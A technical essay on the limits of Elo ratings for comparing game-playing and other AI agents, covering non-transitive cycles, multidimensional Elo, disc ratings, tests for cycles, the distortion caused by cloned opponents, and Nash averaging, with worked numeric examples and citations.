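Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that agent $i$ beats agent $j$. The *log-odds* are

$$a_{ij}=\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{p_{ji}}$$

Under Elo's formula, $a_{ij}$ is proportional to the rating difference $R_i-R_j$. Going round any three agents, the differences cancel:

$$a_{ij}+a_{jk}+a_{ki}=0$$

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings can reproduce a win matrix exactly if and only if this sum is zero for every triple. If the sum is always zero, we can construct the ratings by choosing any agent $k$ and rating every other agent by its log-odds of beating $k$, with $k$ itself rated zero. The condition then gives $a_{ij}=a_{ik}-a_{jk}$, so the rating differences reproduce every win probability.

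If A is a 3-to-1 favourite against B, and B is a 2-to-1 favourite against C, then A must be a 6-to-1 favourite against C. Any other odds break the condition, even if A is still the favourite against C. In the transitive pool from the first section, where A beat B 70% of the time, the sum is 0.847 + 0.405 − 1.386 = −0.134. This is close to zero, so Elo's predictions there were off by only about a percentage point. If rock, paper and scissors each won their favourable match-up 90% of the time, the sum would be 6.59.

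### Splitting the log-odds into two parts

Any matrix of log-odds splits into a part that ratings can explain and a remainder. For $n$ agents, the rating $r_i$ is the average of row $i$, counting the agent's zero against itself:

$$r_i=\frac1n\sum_j a_{ij},\qquad a_{ij}=(r_i-r_j)+\tilde a_{ij}$$

The differences $r_i-r_j$ are the *transitive part*, and $\tilde a_{ij}$ is the *cyclic remainder*. The remainder for a pair is also the average of the triple sums containing that pair, over all $n$ choices of third agent (choosing $i$ or $j$ contributes zero).

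In an invented pool, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. A's row of log-odds against A, B and C is 0, 1.386 and −0.405, which averages 0.327. B's row averages −0.180 and C's averages −0.147.

| | Actual win rate | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic remainder | Win rate predicted by the transitive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% | 1.39 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 62% |
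| B against C | 70% | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.88 | 49% |
| C against A | 60% | 0.41 | −0.47 | 0.88 | 38% |

The ratings predict the wrong favourite in two of the three match-ups. With only three agents, the remainder, which is the part of the log-odds that the ratings don't explain, has the same size in each match-up around the cycle. It is a third of the triple sum of 2.64, or 0.88. If the three ratings were equal, each agent would beat the next one in the cycle 71% of the time.

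The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the sum of squares of the original log-odds. Here the cyclic remainder accounts for 83% of that total, which is the share that the ratings don't capture.

Balduzzi and colleagues describe Elo as essentially a uniform average of log-odds. The usual method fits ratings to win rates instead of log-odds, so its ratings differ slightly from these averages. In this pool, the usual fit rates B and C equally and puts A 70 points ahead of them, while the averages put C about 6 points above B.

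### Multidimensional Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues propose an extension that keeps the ratings and adds a compact description of the remainder. In its simplest form, each agent has a rating $r_i$ and two coordinates, $x_i$ and $y_i$:

$$\hat p_{ij}=\sigma\big(r_i-r_j+x_iy_j-y_ix_j\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The coordinates place each agent at a point on a plane. If the points for $i$ and $j$ lie at distances $\rho_i$ and $\rho_j$ from the origin and at angles $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$, the new term equals

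$$\rho_i\,\rho_j\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

An agent's angle represents its style, and its distance from the origin determines how much style matters in its games. Each agent has an advantage over opponents up to half a turn ahead of it and a disadvantage against those up to half a turn behind. The effect is greatest at a quarter turn and is zero when two agents have the same or opposite angles. Three agents spaced evenly around a circle form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. A circle of radius 1.01 exactly reproduces the remainder of 0.88 in the table above.

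One pair of coordinates can't describe every pool of agents. Adding more pairs gives a closer fit but requires estimating more numbers from the same games.

### The Go example

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on published results for eight Go programs. Seven were variants of AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, with some of its components switched off, and the eighth was Zen, an unrelated program. Elo did particularly poorly on three of them: AlphaGo with only its value network, which estimates who is winning; AlphaGo with only its policy network, which suggests moves; and Zen.

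| | Elo's prediction | Actual result | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network beats policy network | 41% | 70% | 72% |
| Policy network beats Zen | 67% | 100% | 98% |
| Zen beats value network | 42% | 60% | 55% |

The actual results form a cycle. Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three match-ups, while multidimensional Elo predicts the right one in all three.

Over all eight programs, the error was 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 for multidimensional Elo. This error is the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and actual win rates, so a typical prediction was off by about 11 percentage points under Elo and 5 under multidimensional Elo. Logistic loss improved less, from 1.41 to 1.27. The three match-ups in the table, out of 28 pairs, account for about 60% of Elo's squared error.

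This evidence is weaker than it looks. Multidimensional Elo uses 24 numbers, three per program, to describe 28 win rates, so it should fit them closely even if it would predict new games poorly. Some of the win rates come from very few games. Zen's 60% against the value network has a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 88%, the same interval that three wins in five games would give. The value network could therefore be slightly better than Zen, in which case there would be no cycle.

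*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) had already pointed out this cycle, using it to show that non-transitive results can appear when an unrelated program joins the pool. The published win rates among the seven AlphaGo variants are transitive. A developer who tests only checkpoints of one program could therefore find a transitive ranking and miss a cycle that includes one of those checkpoints and a rival built differently.

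### Better predictions without a best agent

Multidimensional Elo predicts which opponents an agent is likely to lose to, but it doesn't determine which agent a developer should keep. Rotating all the agents' coordinates by the same angle leaves every prediction unchanged, so no direction on the plane is better than another. The ratings $r_i$ still rank the agents, but they are the same kind of average as before. In the invented pool above, A has the highest rating and still loses to C 60% of the time.

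To choose an agent, the developer has to decide which opponents matter. A is the best choice against an opponent known to play like B, but C is the best choice against one that plays like A. A plain Elo rating gives equal weight to every opponent in the pool, and a developer who reads only the rating may not notice that this is also a decision about which opponents matter.

### Do cycles matter among strong agents?

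The spinning-top hypothesis of Czarnecki and colleagues implies roughly that strong agents rarely form cycles, so a developer choosing between good checkpoints could mostly ignore the problem. They argue that games people enjoy have to reward practice, which makes them largely transitive, and also have to allow many styles. At middling levels, one style can counter another, but near perfect play few styles survive and the result depends mostly on skill. Variety also shrinks at the lowest levels, because few strategies lose to nearly everything, which gives the spinning-top shape.

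Their main theorem concerns the wide middle. It applies to games in which each player can send the other $n$ bits of information through its moves while either side can still win. In such a game, one can write down *any* pattern of wins, draws and losses among $2^n$ strategies (rounded down) and find strategies that produce it. The proof builds them directly:

1. Each strategy has a number and spells it out in its opening moves.
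2. Each strategy reads its opponent's number from the opponent's moves.
3. Both look up the pair in a shared table of results and play so that the listed result occurs.

If the table lists a cycle, the strategies form one. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. In Go, each player can encode a number by placing stones on its own half of the board. This allows at least 1,000 bits, and so a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota allows at least 36,000 bits.

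These strategies are artificial, since they use their opening moves to signal and then sometimes lose on purpose, which no sensible training process would teach. The theorem shows that enormous cycles exist in these games, but not that trained agents form such cycles or that cycles become rarer near the top of the skill range. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the shape itself needs experimental evidence.

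That evidence comes from nine games. Even noughts and crosses has more than $10^{567}$ distinct strategies, so the agents tested were only a sample. For most games, the sample was about 1,000 agents generated by two standard search algorithms with different search limits and random seeds, plus some agents that tried to lose. The StarCraft agents came from AlphaStar's training.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* measured cycles by *Nash clustering*. The method computes a Nash equilibrium of the whole pool, groups the agents that have positive probability in it as the first cluster, removes them, and repeats the process on the rest. A large cluster means that many agents are needed to cover one another's weaknesses at that level. Clusters were largest at medium strength and shrank towards both ends, as the hypothesis predicts, though in Go on a 3×3 board the strongest level still needed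 more than one agent. Colonel Blotto, a game invented for study rather than play, didn't have the spinning-top shape.

The sampling may have produced some of this shape. Two deep searches with different seeds often choose the same moves, and the researchers removed duplicates, so the sample may contain few distinct strong agents even if the game allows many. Varying the seed also isn't a search for counter-strategies. AlphaStar's exploiters were trained to find them, and millions of cycles involved these exploiters.

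*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 10,000 online human games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess). It grouped players by Elo rating, estimated how each group scored against each other group, and again found the most cycles in the middle of the rating range. But where two groups had no recorded games, it filled in the result that Elo predicts. Those filled-in results can't form cycles among themselves, so if the highest and lowest groups had the fewest games, as is usual on a public site, this step would by itself make those groups look more transitive.

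Even if the hypothesis is correct, a pool has to be large enough for selection to reach the strongest agents. Czarnecki and colleagues ran a selection process on their sampled agents, repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a pool with the weakest available agent that beat the pool on average. Small pools kept cycling in every game. Above a critical size, the process reached the strongest agents in almost every case, but that size depended on the game, and a developer doesn't know it in advance.

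### Transitive but not additive

Elo can also rank agents wrongly when there are no cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, use a family of three-agent pools in which A beats both B and C, narrowly, and B beats C by a wide margin. Here is one member of the family:

| | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
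| A beats B | 55% | 41% |
| A beats C | 55% | 69% |
| B beats C | 90% | 76% |

Suppose A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 90% of the time. The order A, B, C gives the correct favorite in every pairing. But if every pair plays equally often, fitted Elo ratings rank the agents by the sum of their win rates, which is 1.10 for A and 1.35 for B. B is therefore rated 63 points above A, which wrongly implies that B will win most of their games. In general, if A beats both others with probability $\gamma$ and B beats C with probability $\delta$, Elo puts B first whenever $\delta>3\gamma-1$.

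B is the better choice for a developer who wants the higher average win rate over this pool. Its average is higher mostly because it beats the weakest agent so often. A is better for a developer who wants an agent that no rival in the pool beats more often than not. The triple sum for this pool is 2.20, almost as large as for the 80-70-60 cycle above. A large sum shows that Elo's assumption fails, but not that there is a cycle, so the name "cyclic remainder" is a little misleading.

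The *disc rating* that Bertrand and colleagues propose instead gives each agent two numbers, a strength $s_i$ and a consistency $v_i$. When every consistency is positive,

$$\hat p_{ij}=\sigma\big(v_iv_j(s_i-s_j)\big)$$

The agent with the higher strength is always the favourite, and the two consistencies determine by how much. A very consistent agent reliably beats weaker opponents and reliably loses to stronger ones. If every consistency is 1, the formula reduces to Elo. These values reproduce the pool above:

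| | Strength | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.10 |
| B | 1 | 2.10 |
| C | 0 | 1.05 |

A has the greatest strength but such low consistency that all its games are close. Other sets of values fit equally well, so their sizes mean little on their own.

The disc rating models the log-odds using only the $x_iy_j-y_ix_j$ term from multidimensional Elo, without a separate Elo rating. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, apart from borderline cases, a pool described by one such term forms one big cycle if the agents' points $(x_i, y_i)$ surround the origin and is fully transitive otherwise. They also prove that when several terms add up to a win matrix, at most one of them is transitive.

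They tested the models by hiding 20% of the match-ups and predicting them from the rest, which is a fairer test than the Go comparison. On the win matrices that Czarnecki and colleagues collected, the disc rating had a lower average error than either Elo or multidimensional Elo, and it used fewer numbers per agent than multidimensional Elo. The gains were largest in games known for cycles, such as Colonel Blotto and Kuhn poker, a very simple form of poker. Extra numbers per agent made predictions worse on matrices of pure noise and didn't help in Connect Four. The researchers have no explanation for the Connect Four result.

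A single disc term isn't always enough. On an artificial pool whose log-odds were half Elo and half cycle, the typical error was about 19 percentage points with Elo and 18 with one disc term. Adding a second disc term reduced it to 5.

Bertrand and colleagues also fitted the disc rating to 4.7 million chess games and 1.7 million StarCraft games between people. When they kept only pairs of chess players with more than 80 games against each other, the main term was fully transitive. StarCraft looked less transitive, even with more than 200 games per pair. The chess result supports the idea that strong players of some games form few cycles, but a transitive main term doesn't rule out smaller cycles in the rest of the matrix.

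The disc rating can also fail on transitive pools. Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, construct some that it orders wrongly, and one that splits into two cyclic terms with no transitive term. They show that the transitive part of multidimensional Elo can get the order wrong too. To fix this, they propose *hyperbolic Elo*, which compresses the winning margins until narrow and wide wins count almost equally, then fits Elo, then reverses the compression. They prove that with enough compression this gives the correct order for any transitive pool without ties. In the example above, A beats two opponents, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first.

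But the proof assumes that the win rates are known exactly. With real data, compression gives an estimated win rate of 51% almost as much influence as one of 90%, and if the 51% estimate comes from 200 games, the true rate could easily be below 50%.

### RoboPhD's statement about cycles

RoboPhD uses Elo to select database-query programs, and its developers, Borthwick and Ash, list cycles as a reason for this choice. They write in their earlier paper that Elo "naturally accommodates rock-paper-scissors dynamics", in which A beats B on one sample of questions, B beats C on another and C beats A on a third.

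Elo does keep working when this happens. Suppose three agents start at 1500 with $K=32$, and each beats the next once:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 |
| After A beats B | 1516 | 1484 | 1500 |
| After B beats C | 1516 | 1501 | 1483 |
| After C beats A | 1498 | 1501 | 1501 |

The ratings end within two points of where they began because Elo averages over the cycle. Three identical agents that split their games evenly would also end up with nearly equal ratings, so nobody could tell from the ratings that a cycle had occurred. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (Bailey, 2025), which ranks language-model agents by judged comparisons of their answers, correctly notes that a single scale can't represent such cycles.

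The pattern that Borthwick and Ash describe also need not be a cycle. One result on each of three different samples could come from chance, or from one sample happening to suit one program. A single RoboPhD round can't produce a cycle, because it ranks all three programs by their scores on the same questions. A real cycle can only appear across rounds. For example, suppose that three kinds of question sample are equally common:

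| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | A | B | C |
| Sample 2 | B | C | A |
| Sample 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B on two samples out of three, B beats C on two out of three, and C beats A on two out of three. Elo rates all three the same on average.

Averaging does little harm here, because RoboPhD is meant to produce one program that is accurate over all databases, and average accuracy is a sensible measure of that. But the average doesn't show which program is good at which kind of database. The language model that writes the next program could use that information, and RoboPhD supplies some of it in error reports that are separate from the ratings.

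### Testing a pool for cycles

A developer can check whether Elo's assumption holds before relying on the ratings. The test needs results for every pair of agents, because the result for a pair that has never played can only be estimated with a model.

1. **Estimate every pair's win rate.** Each pair should play the same number of games, with sides or starting positions swapped equally often. If one agent wins every game, adding half a win to each side keeps the log-odds finite.

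2. **Compute the triple sums with error bars.** If each pair has played $n$ games without draws, the standard error of $a_{ij}+a_{jk}+a_{ki}$ is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n\,p_{ij}p_{ji}}+\frac{1}{n\,p_{jk}p_{kj}}+\frac{1}{n\,p_{ki}p_{ik}}}$$

With 200 games per pair and fairly even match-ups, the standard error of the triple sum is about 0.24. A cycle in which each agent beats the next 54% of the time has a triple sum of 0.48, which is just two standard errors. None of the three win rates would be clearly above 50% by itself.

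3. **Check the direction of each result.** A triple sum far from zero shows only that Elo's assumption fails. For a cycle, each agent must also beat the next more than half the time, and each of those three win rates needs its own error bar.

4. **Allow for the number of triples.** Ten agents form 120 triples and thirty form 4,060. If Elo's assumption were exactly true, about 5% of the sums would still lie more than two standard errors from zero, or roughly 200 of the 4,060. Counting apparent cycles is even less reliable. Three equally strong agents will show a cycle by chance a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of winners are cycles. To see how many to expect, a developer can simulate the same schedule of games many times from the fitted Elo ratings and count the large sums and cycles in each simulation.

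5. **Compare predictions on held-out games.** The developer fits Elo and a model that allows cycles to a random 80% of the games, then compares their logistic losses on the other 20%. Holding out some games from every pair tests how well the models predict familiar match-ups. Hiding whole pairs, as Bertrand and colleagues did, tests predictions for match-ups that have never happened. Bootstrapping the comparison shows whether the difference is larger than the noise.

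Three AlphaZero-style checkpoints that Li and colleagues trained for Xiangqi show why steps 2 and 3 are separate. Call them black, red and blue. Black beat red with probability 0.62, red beat blue with 0.54, and blue beat black with 0.63. (The paper misprints the last pairing, but only this reading gives the cycle it describes.) Each pair played at least 100 games. The triple sum is

$$0.49+0.16+0.53=1.18$$

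With 100 games per pair and no draws, the standard error is 0.35, so the sum is more than three standard errors from zero. Elo's assumption almost certainly fails for these checkpoints, unless the researchers chose them from many because they looked cyclic.

The cycle itself is less certain, because red's 54% win rate against blue is less than one standard error above 50%. If the true rate is 48%, blue beats both red and black, black beats red, and there is no cycle. It would take about 625 games between red and blue for a 54% win rate to be two standard errors above 50%.

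For steps 2 to 5, it helps to include at least one agent from outside the training run, such as a scripted bot or another team's program. The AlphaGo variants looked transitive until Zen was added to the pool. If the model that allows cycles then does better on the held-out test, the developer should read the top-rated agent's row of the win matrix, starting with the opponents that beat it, before keeping that agent.

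## How duplicate opponents distort Elo, and how Nash averaging removes the distortion

An Elo rating depends on who else is in the pool, including how many copies of each opponent it contains. Balduzzi and colleagues show this with a cycle of three agents. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, which is a log-odds of 4.6. Then an exact copy of C joins the pool:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Row average | Row average with a second C |
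|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | −1.15 |
| **B** | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 0 | +1.15 |
| **C** | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The copy adds a second −4.6 to A's row and a second +4.6 to B's. A's average becomes (0 + 4.6 − 4.6 − 4.6)/4 = −1.15, and B's becomes +1.15. On Elo's scale, these averages put B 400 points ahead of A, even though no agent plays any differently. The usual fit to win rates gives a gap of about 180 points, which predicts that B will beat A in 74% of their games, when B actually wins 1%.

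A *clone* is an agent, like the second C, whose results against every other agent match those of an agent already in the pool. Adding more clones increases the distortion, and with ten copies of C, B's average rises to 3.45, or about 600 Elo points. Anyone who can add agents to a pool can therefore raise an agent's rating by adding copies of an opponent it beats, or lower it by adding copies of an opponent it loses to.

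Copies of an agent distort Elo ratings only where Elo's assumption already fails. If rating differences reproduce every win rate exactly, the same ratings still fit after any number of copies join. When agents beat each other in a cycle, the ratings are a compromise between conflicting results, and each copy gives the copied agent's results more weight.

Duplicate test questions cause the same problem. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2025) ranked 17 language models by comparing their answers to 500 prompts. They then added copies of prompts on which one top-ranked model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Its Elo rank had already fallen a long way after 250 copies, but it stayed first under their equilibrium-based ratings even after 500 copies. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge and may have favoured its own answers, but that doesn't affect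 the comparison much, because both methods used the same judgments.

### How copying winners produces clones

Population-based training routinely creates clones, though developers rarely add them on purpose. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes copying an agent and randomly changing only the copy's training settings, such as its learning rate. These settings affect what the copy learns next, so at first it plays exactly like its parent.

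In that paper's experiments, fitness was a measure such as a game score or validation accuracy, so copying one agent left the fitness of the others unchanged. When fitness is Elo, as in the soccer project of Liu and colleagues, each copy can also change the ratings of agents not involved in the copying. Balduzzi and colleagues warn about combining copying with Elo.

Suppose a population consists of the three agents in the cycle and a weak agent, W, which loses to each of them 99% of the time. The table shows row averages as the algorithm replaces low-rated agents:

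| | First place | Second place | Third place | Fourth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A: 1.15 | B: 1.15 | C: 1.15 | W: −3.45 |
| After a copy of C replaces W | A: −1.15 | B: 1.15 | C: 0 | C: 0 |
| After a copy of B replaces A | B: 2.30 | B: 2.30 | C: −2.30 | C: −2.30 |

The places are slots in the population, not ranks. W must be replaced by a copy of one of the other three. They are equally good candidates, and C is chosen at random. This helps B, which now has two opponents it beats. A, which had been level with B, drops to the bottom, and a copy of B replaces it, even though A would beat B 99% of the time. Nothing left in the population beats B, and copies of B soon replace both Cs.

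The agent that takes over is always the one that beats whichever agent the algorithm copies first. If the algorithm had randomly replaced W with A, the population would have ended up as four copies of C, and if it had replaced W with B, as four copies of A.

The example uses a tiny population, but in a population of 32 otherwise evenly matched agents, replacing one agent with a second C would still open a gap of about 21 Elo points between A and B. The soccer project's rule allowed one agent to overwrite another at roughly that gap. The example also leaves out learning between replacements, which would make the copies less alike. The project's slow rating updates and waiting periods gave copies time to diverge before the ratings shifted, which probably reduced the problem.

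*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes population-based training as a greedy process that can lead to poor performance later. Its example is a learning rate that drops too early. Discarding A is greedy in a similar way, since the algorithm deletes A for its low rating at that moment, even though A is the only agent that could have exposed B's weakness.

### Nash averaging step by step

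Nash averaging also scores an agent by its average log-odds, but it chooses the weight of each opponent from the results instead of counting every agent in the pool equally. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the win matrix and convert each entry to log-odds, $a_{ij}$.
2. Treat this table as a game between two players. Each picks an agent without seeing the other's choice, and receives the log-odds of their agent beating the other one. If they choose at random with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_j$, the first player's expected payoff is $\sum_{i,j}p_i\,a_{ij}\,q_j$.
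3. Find a Nash equilibrium of this game. If there are several, take the mixture $p^*$ with the greatest *entropy*, $H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, which is larger when the probabilities are more even.
4. Score each agent by its expected log-odds against that mixture:

$$n_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,p^*_j$$

Neither player can guarantee an average payoff above zero, and the equilibria are the mixtures that beat or tie every agent in the pool on average:

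$$\sum_i p_i\,a_{ij}\ge 0\quad\text{for every agent } j$$

It follows that no agent's score can be above zero. (The appendix of the 2018 paper prints this condition with the sign reversed, but Balduzzi and colleagues give it correctly in their 2019 paper.)

For the original cycle, let the weights of the three agents be $a$, $b$ and $c$. The mixture at least breaks even against A only if $c\ge b$, since C beats A and B loses to A. Similarly, at least breaking even against B requires $a\ge c$, and against C it requires $b\ge a$. All three conditions hold only when the weights are equal, so each is one third.

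When the second C joins, the same conditions apply to the combined weight of the two Cs. A and B keep one third each, and the copies can share the remaining third in any proportion. Entropy is greatest when they share it equally:

| | A | B | C | Copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |
| Weight after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Score after | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's score, for example, is 4.6/3 − 4.6/6 − 4.6/6 = 0. All the scores are still zero, as they were before the copy joined.

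### Computing the equilibrium

A *linear program*, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can find an equilibrium:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & v\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_i p_i\,a_{ij}\ge v\quad\text{for every } j\\ & \sum_i p_i=1,\quad p_i\ge 0\end{aligned}$$

Here $v$ is the mixture's expected log-odds against the agent that does best against it. The program finds the mixture that maximizes this worst case, and in this game the maximum is always zero. Standard software solves such programs quickly. OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and learning algorithms, lists Nash averaging among its evaluation methods in *Available algorithms*.

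The linear program can't choose between equilibria, because they all reach $v=0$. That choice can affect the scores. Consider an invented pool in which A and B each win half their games against the other, and both beat C and D:

| | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|
| **A wins** | 90% | 60% |
| **B wins** | 60% | 90% |

Any mixture of A and B is an equilibrium. If the solver returns A alone, C scores −2.20 and D scores −0.41. If it returns B alone, the two scores swap, so the ranking of C and D would depend on the solver. The maximum-entropy equilibrium weights A and B equally, and both C and D score −1.30.

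Finding that equilibrium takes a second step, which maximises $H(p)$ over all the mixtures that satisfy the equilibrium condition. Entropy is not linear, so this step needs a different kind of solver. There is exactly one maximum, because entropy is strictly concave and the equilibria form a convex set. Balduzzi and colleagues skipped this step in their demonstration on Atari games and used whatever equilibrium a linear-program solver returned. They suggest that algorithms by Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade (2007) for a related type of equilibrium should find the maximum-entropy one.

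Other game solvers also differ in which equilibrium they find. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) compares two of them, R-NaD and CFR+, on random zero-sum games with many equilibria. In the 162 games that both solved, R-NaD always found the maximum-entropy equilibrium, while CFR+ found one with lower entropy 94% of the time. Both found the maximum-entropy equilibrium in a small game with a duplicated move, so testing a solver on one such game may not reveal that it is unsuitable for Nash averaging.

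### What the theorem guarantees

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Nash averaging has three properties. It is *invariant*, meaning that adding clones changes no scores. It is *continuous* in the sense that small errors in the win matrix can make the mixture only slightly beatable. It is *interpretable* because it gives the expected answer in two simple cases. If every row of log-odds averages zero, all agents get equal weight. If rating differences explain all the log-odds, the top-rated agent gets all the weight, or shares it with any agents tied for the top.

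Researchers in other fields had also arrived at invariance to duplicates. Voting theorists call it independence of clones, as *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper lists Elo and plain averaging among the methods that lack it.

Two clones have the same log-odds against every agent and are even with each other, so every payoff depends only on their combined weight. The equilibria of the enlarged pool are therefore the old equilibria with the original agent's weight split between the clones in any proportion. If the old pool had only one equilibrium, the new equilibrium with the greatest entropy splits that weight evenly and leaves all other weights as they were, so no score changes.

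If the old pool had several equilibria, this argument has a gap. Entropy rewards an even spread over agents, and it counts clones as separate agents. In the pool above, adding a copy of A leaves three agents tied at the top, each with a weight of one third. A and its copy now have two thirds between them, where A alone had one half:

| | Before copying A | After copying A |
|---|---|---|
| C's score | −1.30 | −1.60 |
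| D's score | −1.30 | −1.00 |

So adding a copy of A has put D ahead of C, which the theorem rules out. Marris et al. and Liu et al. also describe Nash averaging as fully clone-invariant in two-player zero-sum games, without mentioning this exception. Liu et al. do recognise the weakness of entropy in games with more players, where they replace it with a measure that counts clones as one.

The exception affects only the scores below the top. A clone never changes which of the existing agents have positive weight, so a developer who wants only the leading group will get the same group with or without the clone. The exception also requires an exact tie between equilibria. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Brandl, 2016) proves that if the payoffs come from a continuous distribution, the equilibrium is unique with probability one, so exact ties are unusual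 in measured results. Exact clones are also unusual, and the next section discusses the different problem this creates.

To show continuity, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in any estimated log-odds. An agent's estimated expected log-odds against the mixture computed from the estimates is at most zero. Its true expected log-odds differs from this by a weighted average of the errors, which is at most $\varepsilon$, so no agent has an advantage of more than $\varepsilon$ over the mixture.

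Suppose ten evenly matched agents play 200 games per pair. The standard error of each log-odds is 0.14, and the largest error among the 45 pairs is typically about 0.35. The theorem then ensures that no agent's advantage over the mixture exceeds the log-odds of a 59% chance of winning. It gives no such bound for the weights, which can change abruptly after a small change in the results.

### When one agent beats all the others

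In a purely transitive pool, Nash averaging gives all the weight to the top agent. Suppose A is a 2-to-1 favourite against B, B is a 3-to-1 favourite against C, and A is a 6-to-1 favourite against C. Each log-odds is then a difference between two ratings, $r_i-r_j$, and the expected payoff of the game splits into two separate parts:

$$\sum_{i,j}p_i(r_i-r_j)q_j=\sum_i p_i r_i-\sum_j q_j r_j$$

Each player affects only one part, and does best by always picking the agent with the highest rating, which is A. The method then scores everyone against A alone:

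| | Average log-odds | Nash average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0 |
| B | 0.14 | −0.69 |
| C | −0.96 | −1.79 |

The gaps between agents are the same in both columns. For a pool like this, Nash averaging gives the Elo ratings shifted to put the top agent at zero, so a developer gains nothing by switching to it.

Elo and Nash averaging can disagree when one agent beats all the others more often than not but the log-odds aren't additive. In the pool from the previous section, A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 90% of the time. Elo puts B first, while Nash averaging gives all the weight to A because no other agent beats it more often than not. Nash averaging then gives almost no information about the order of the other agents. B and C both score −0.20, despite B's 90% win rate against C, because only their games against A count.

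### Ties at the top

The agents with positive weight in an equilibrium are its *support*, and they all score exactly zero. The weighted average of their scores is the mixture's expected log-odds against itself, which is zero. No agent can score above zero, so if any member scored below zero, the average would be below zero too. When the support contains several agents, the method selects a group rather than a single best agent.

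The size of this group depends on how much match-ups affect the results. Brandl studied random games in which no agent has an advantage in overall strength. If the equilibrium is unique, its support always contains an odd number of agents. It can't contain two, for example, because one would beat the other and the player would do better to drop the loser. Brandl proves that every odd-sized set of agents is equally likely to be the support, so on average half the pool ties for first place, and a pool of ten has a single winner only 2% of the time. Real pools usually contain some agents that are better overall, so their leading groups should be smaller.

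Weight doesn't measure strength, so choosing the agent with the most weight doesn't reliably break the tie in favor of the stronger agent. Copying C halved its weight without making it any worse. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their prompt data, where duplicated prompts had equal ratings but noticeably less weight than those ratings would suggest.

Weight can also mislead when there are no clones. In the invented cycle from the previous section, A beat B 80% of the time, B beat C 70% and C beat A 60%. In a three-agent cycle, each agent's weight is proportional to the log-odds of the match-up between the *other two*:

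| | Log-odds between the other two | Weight | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 32% | 0 |
| B | 0.41 | 15% | 0 |
| C | 1.39 | 53% | 0 |

C has the most weight in the mixture because it counters A, which beats B by a wide margin. C loses to B 70% of the time. Elo ranks A first in this pool, while Nash averaging rates all three equally.

The Atari demonstration produced a tie of this kind. Balduzzi and colleagues compared 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 games. In this version of Nash averaging, one side chooses a mixture of players and the other chooses the mixture of games that is hardest for them. The human tied for first with the best programs, and the researchers concluded that AI had not yet surpassed human performance on Atari as a whole. The tie shows that the human was still strong on games where the programs were weak, but not that they were equally good in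 general, because players can tie at the top by being good at different games.

A developer who can deploy several agents could release the mixture and pick one of its members at random for each game. However, the guarantee applies to average log-odds, not the share of games won. In the 80-70-60 cycle, the mixture wins only 49% of its games against B, and the shortfall can be larger when some match-ups are lopsided. To guarantee at least half the games against every agent in the pool, the developer can replace the log-odds with $p_{ij}-\tfrac12$ as the payoff, which Balduzzi and colleagues also allow in their 2019 paper. The weights in this example then become 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. A developer who can release only one agent has to choose from the tied group by another standard, such as how each member does against the opponents it is likely to meet.

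## Limits of Nash averaging and the alternatives to it

Before choosing from a tied group, a developer needs some confidence that it is the right group, and one close match-up can decide that. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example that combines a cycle with an ordinary ranking. In the cyclic part, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 1. In the transitive part, A, B and C have ratings of 1, 0 and −1, and a number $\varepsilon$ sets how much those ratings count:

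$$a_{AB}=1+\varepsilon,\qquad a_{BC}=1+\varepsilon,\qquad a_{CA}=1-2\varepsilon$$

For $\varepsilon$ up to one half, the equilibrium weights are $(1+\varepsilon)/3$ for A and for C, and $(1-2\varepsilon)/3$ for B. At exactly one half, they are (1/2, 0, 1/2). Just above one half, A beats both others, and the weights jump to (1, 0, 0).

| | $\varepsilon=0.49$ | $\varepsilon=0.51$ |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, and B beats C | 81.6% | 81.9% |
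| A beats C | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Weights of A, B and C | 0.497, 0.007, 0.497 | 1, 0, 0 |
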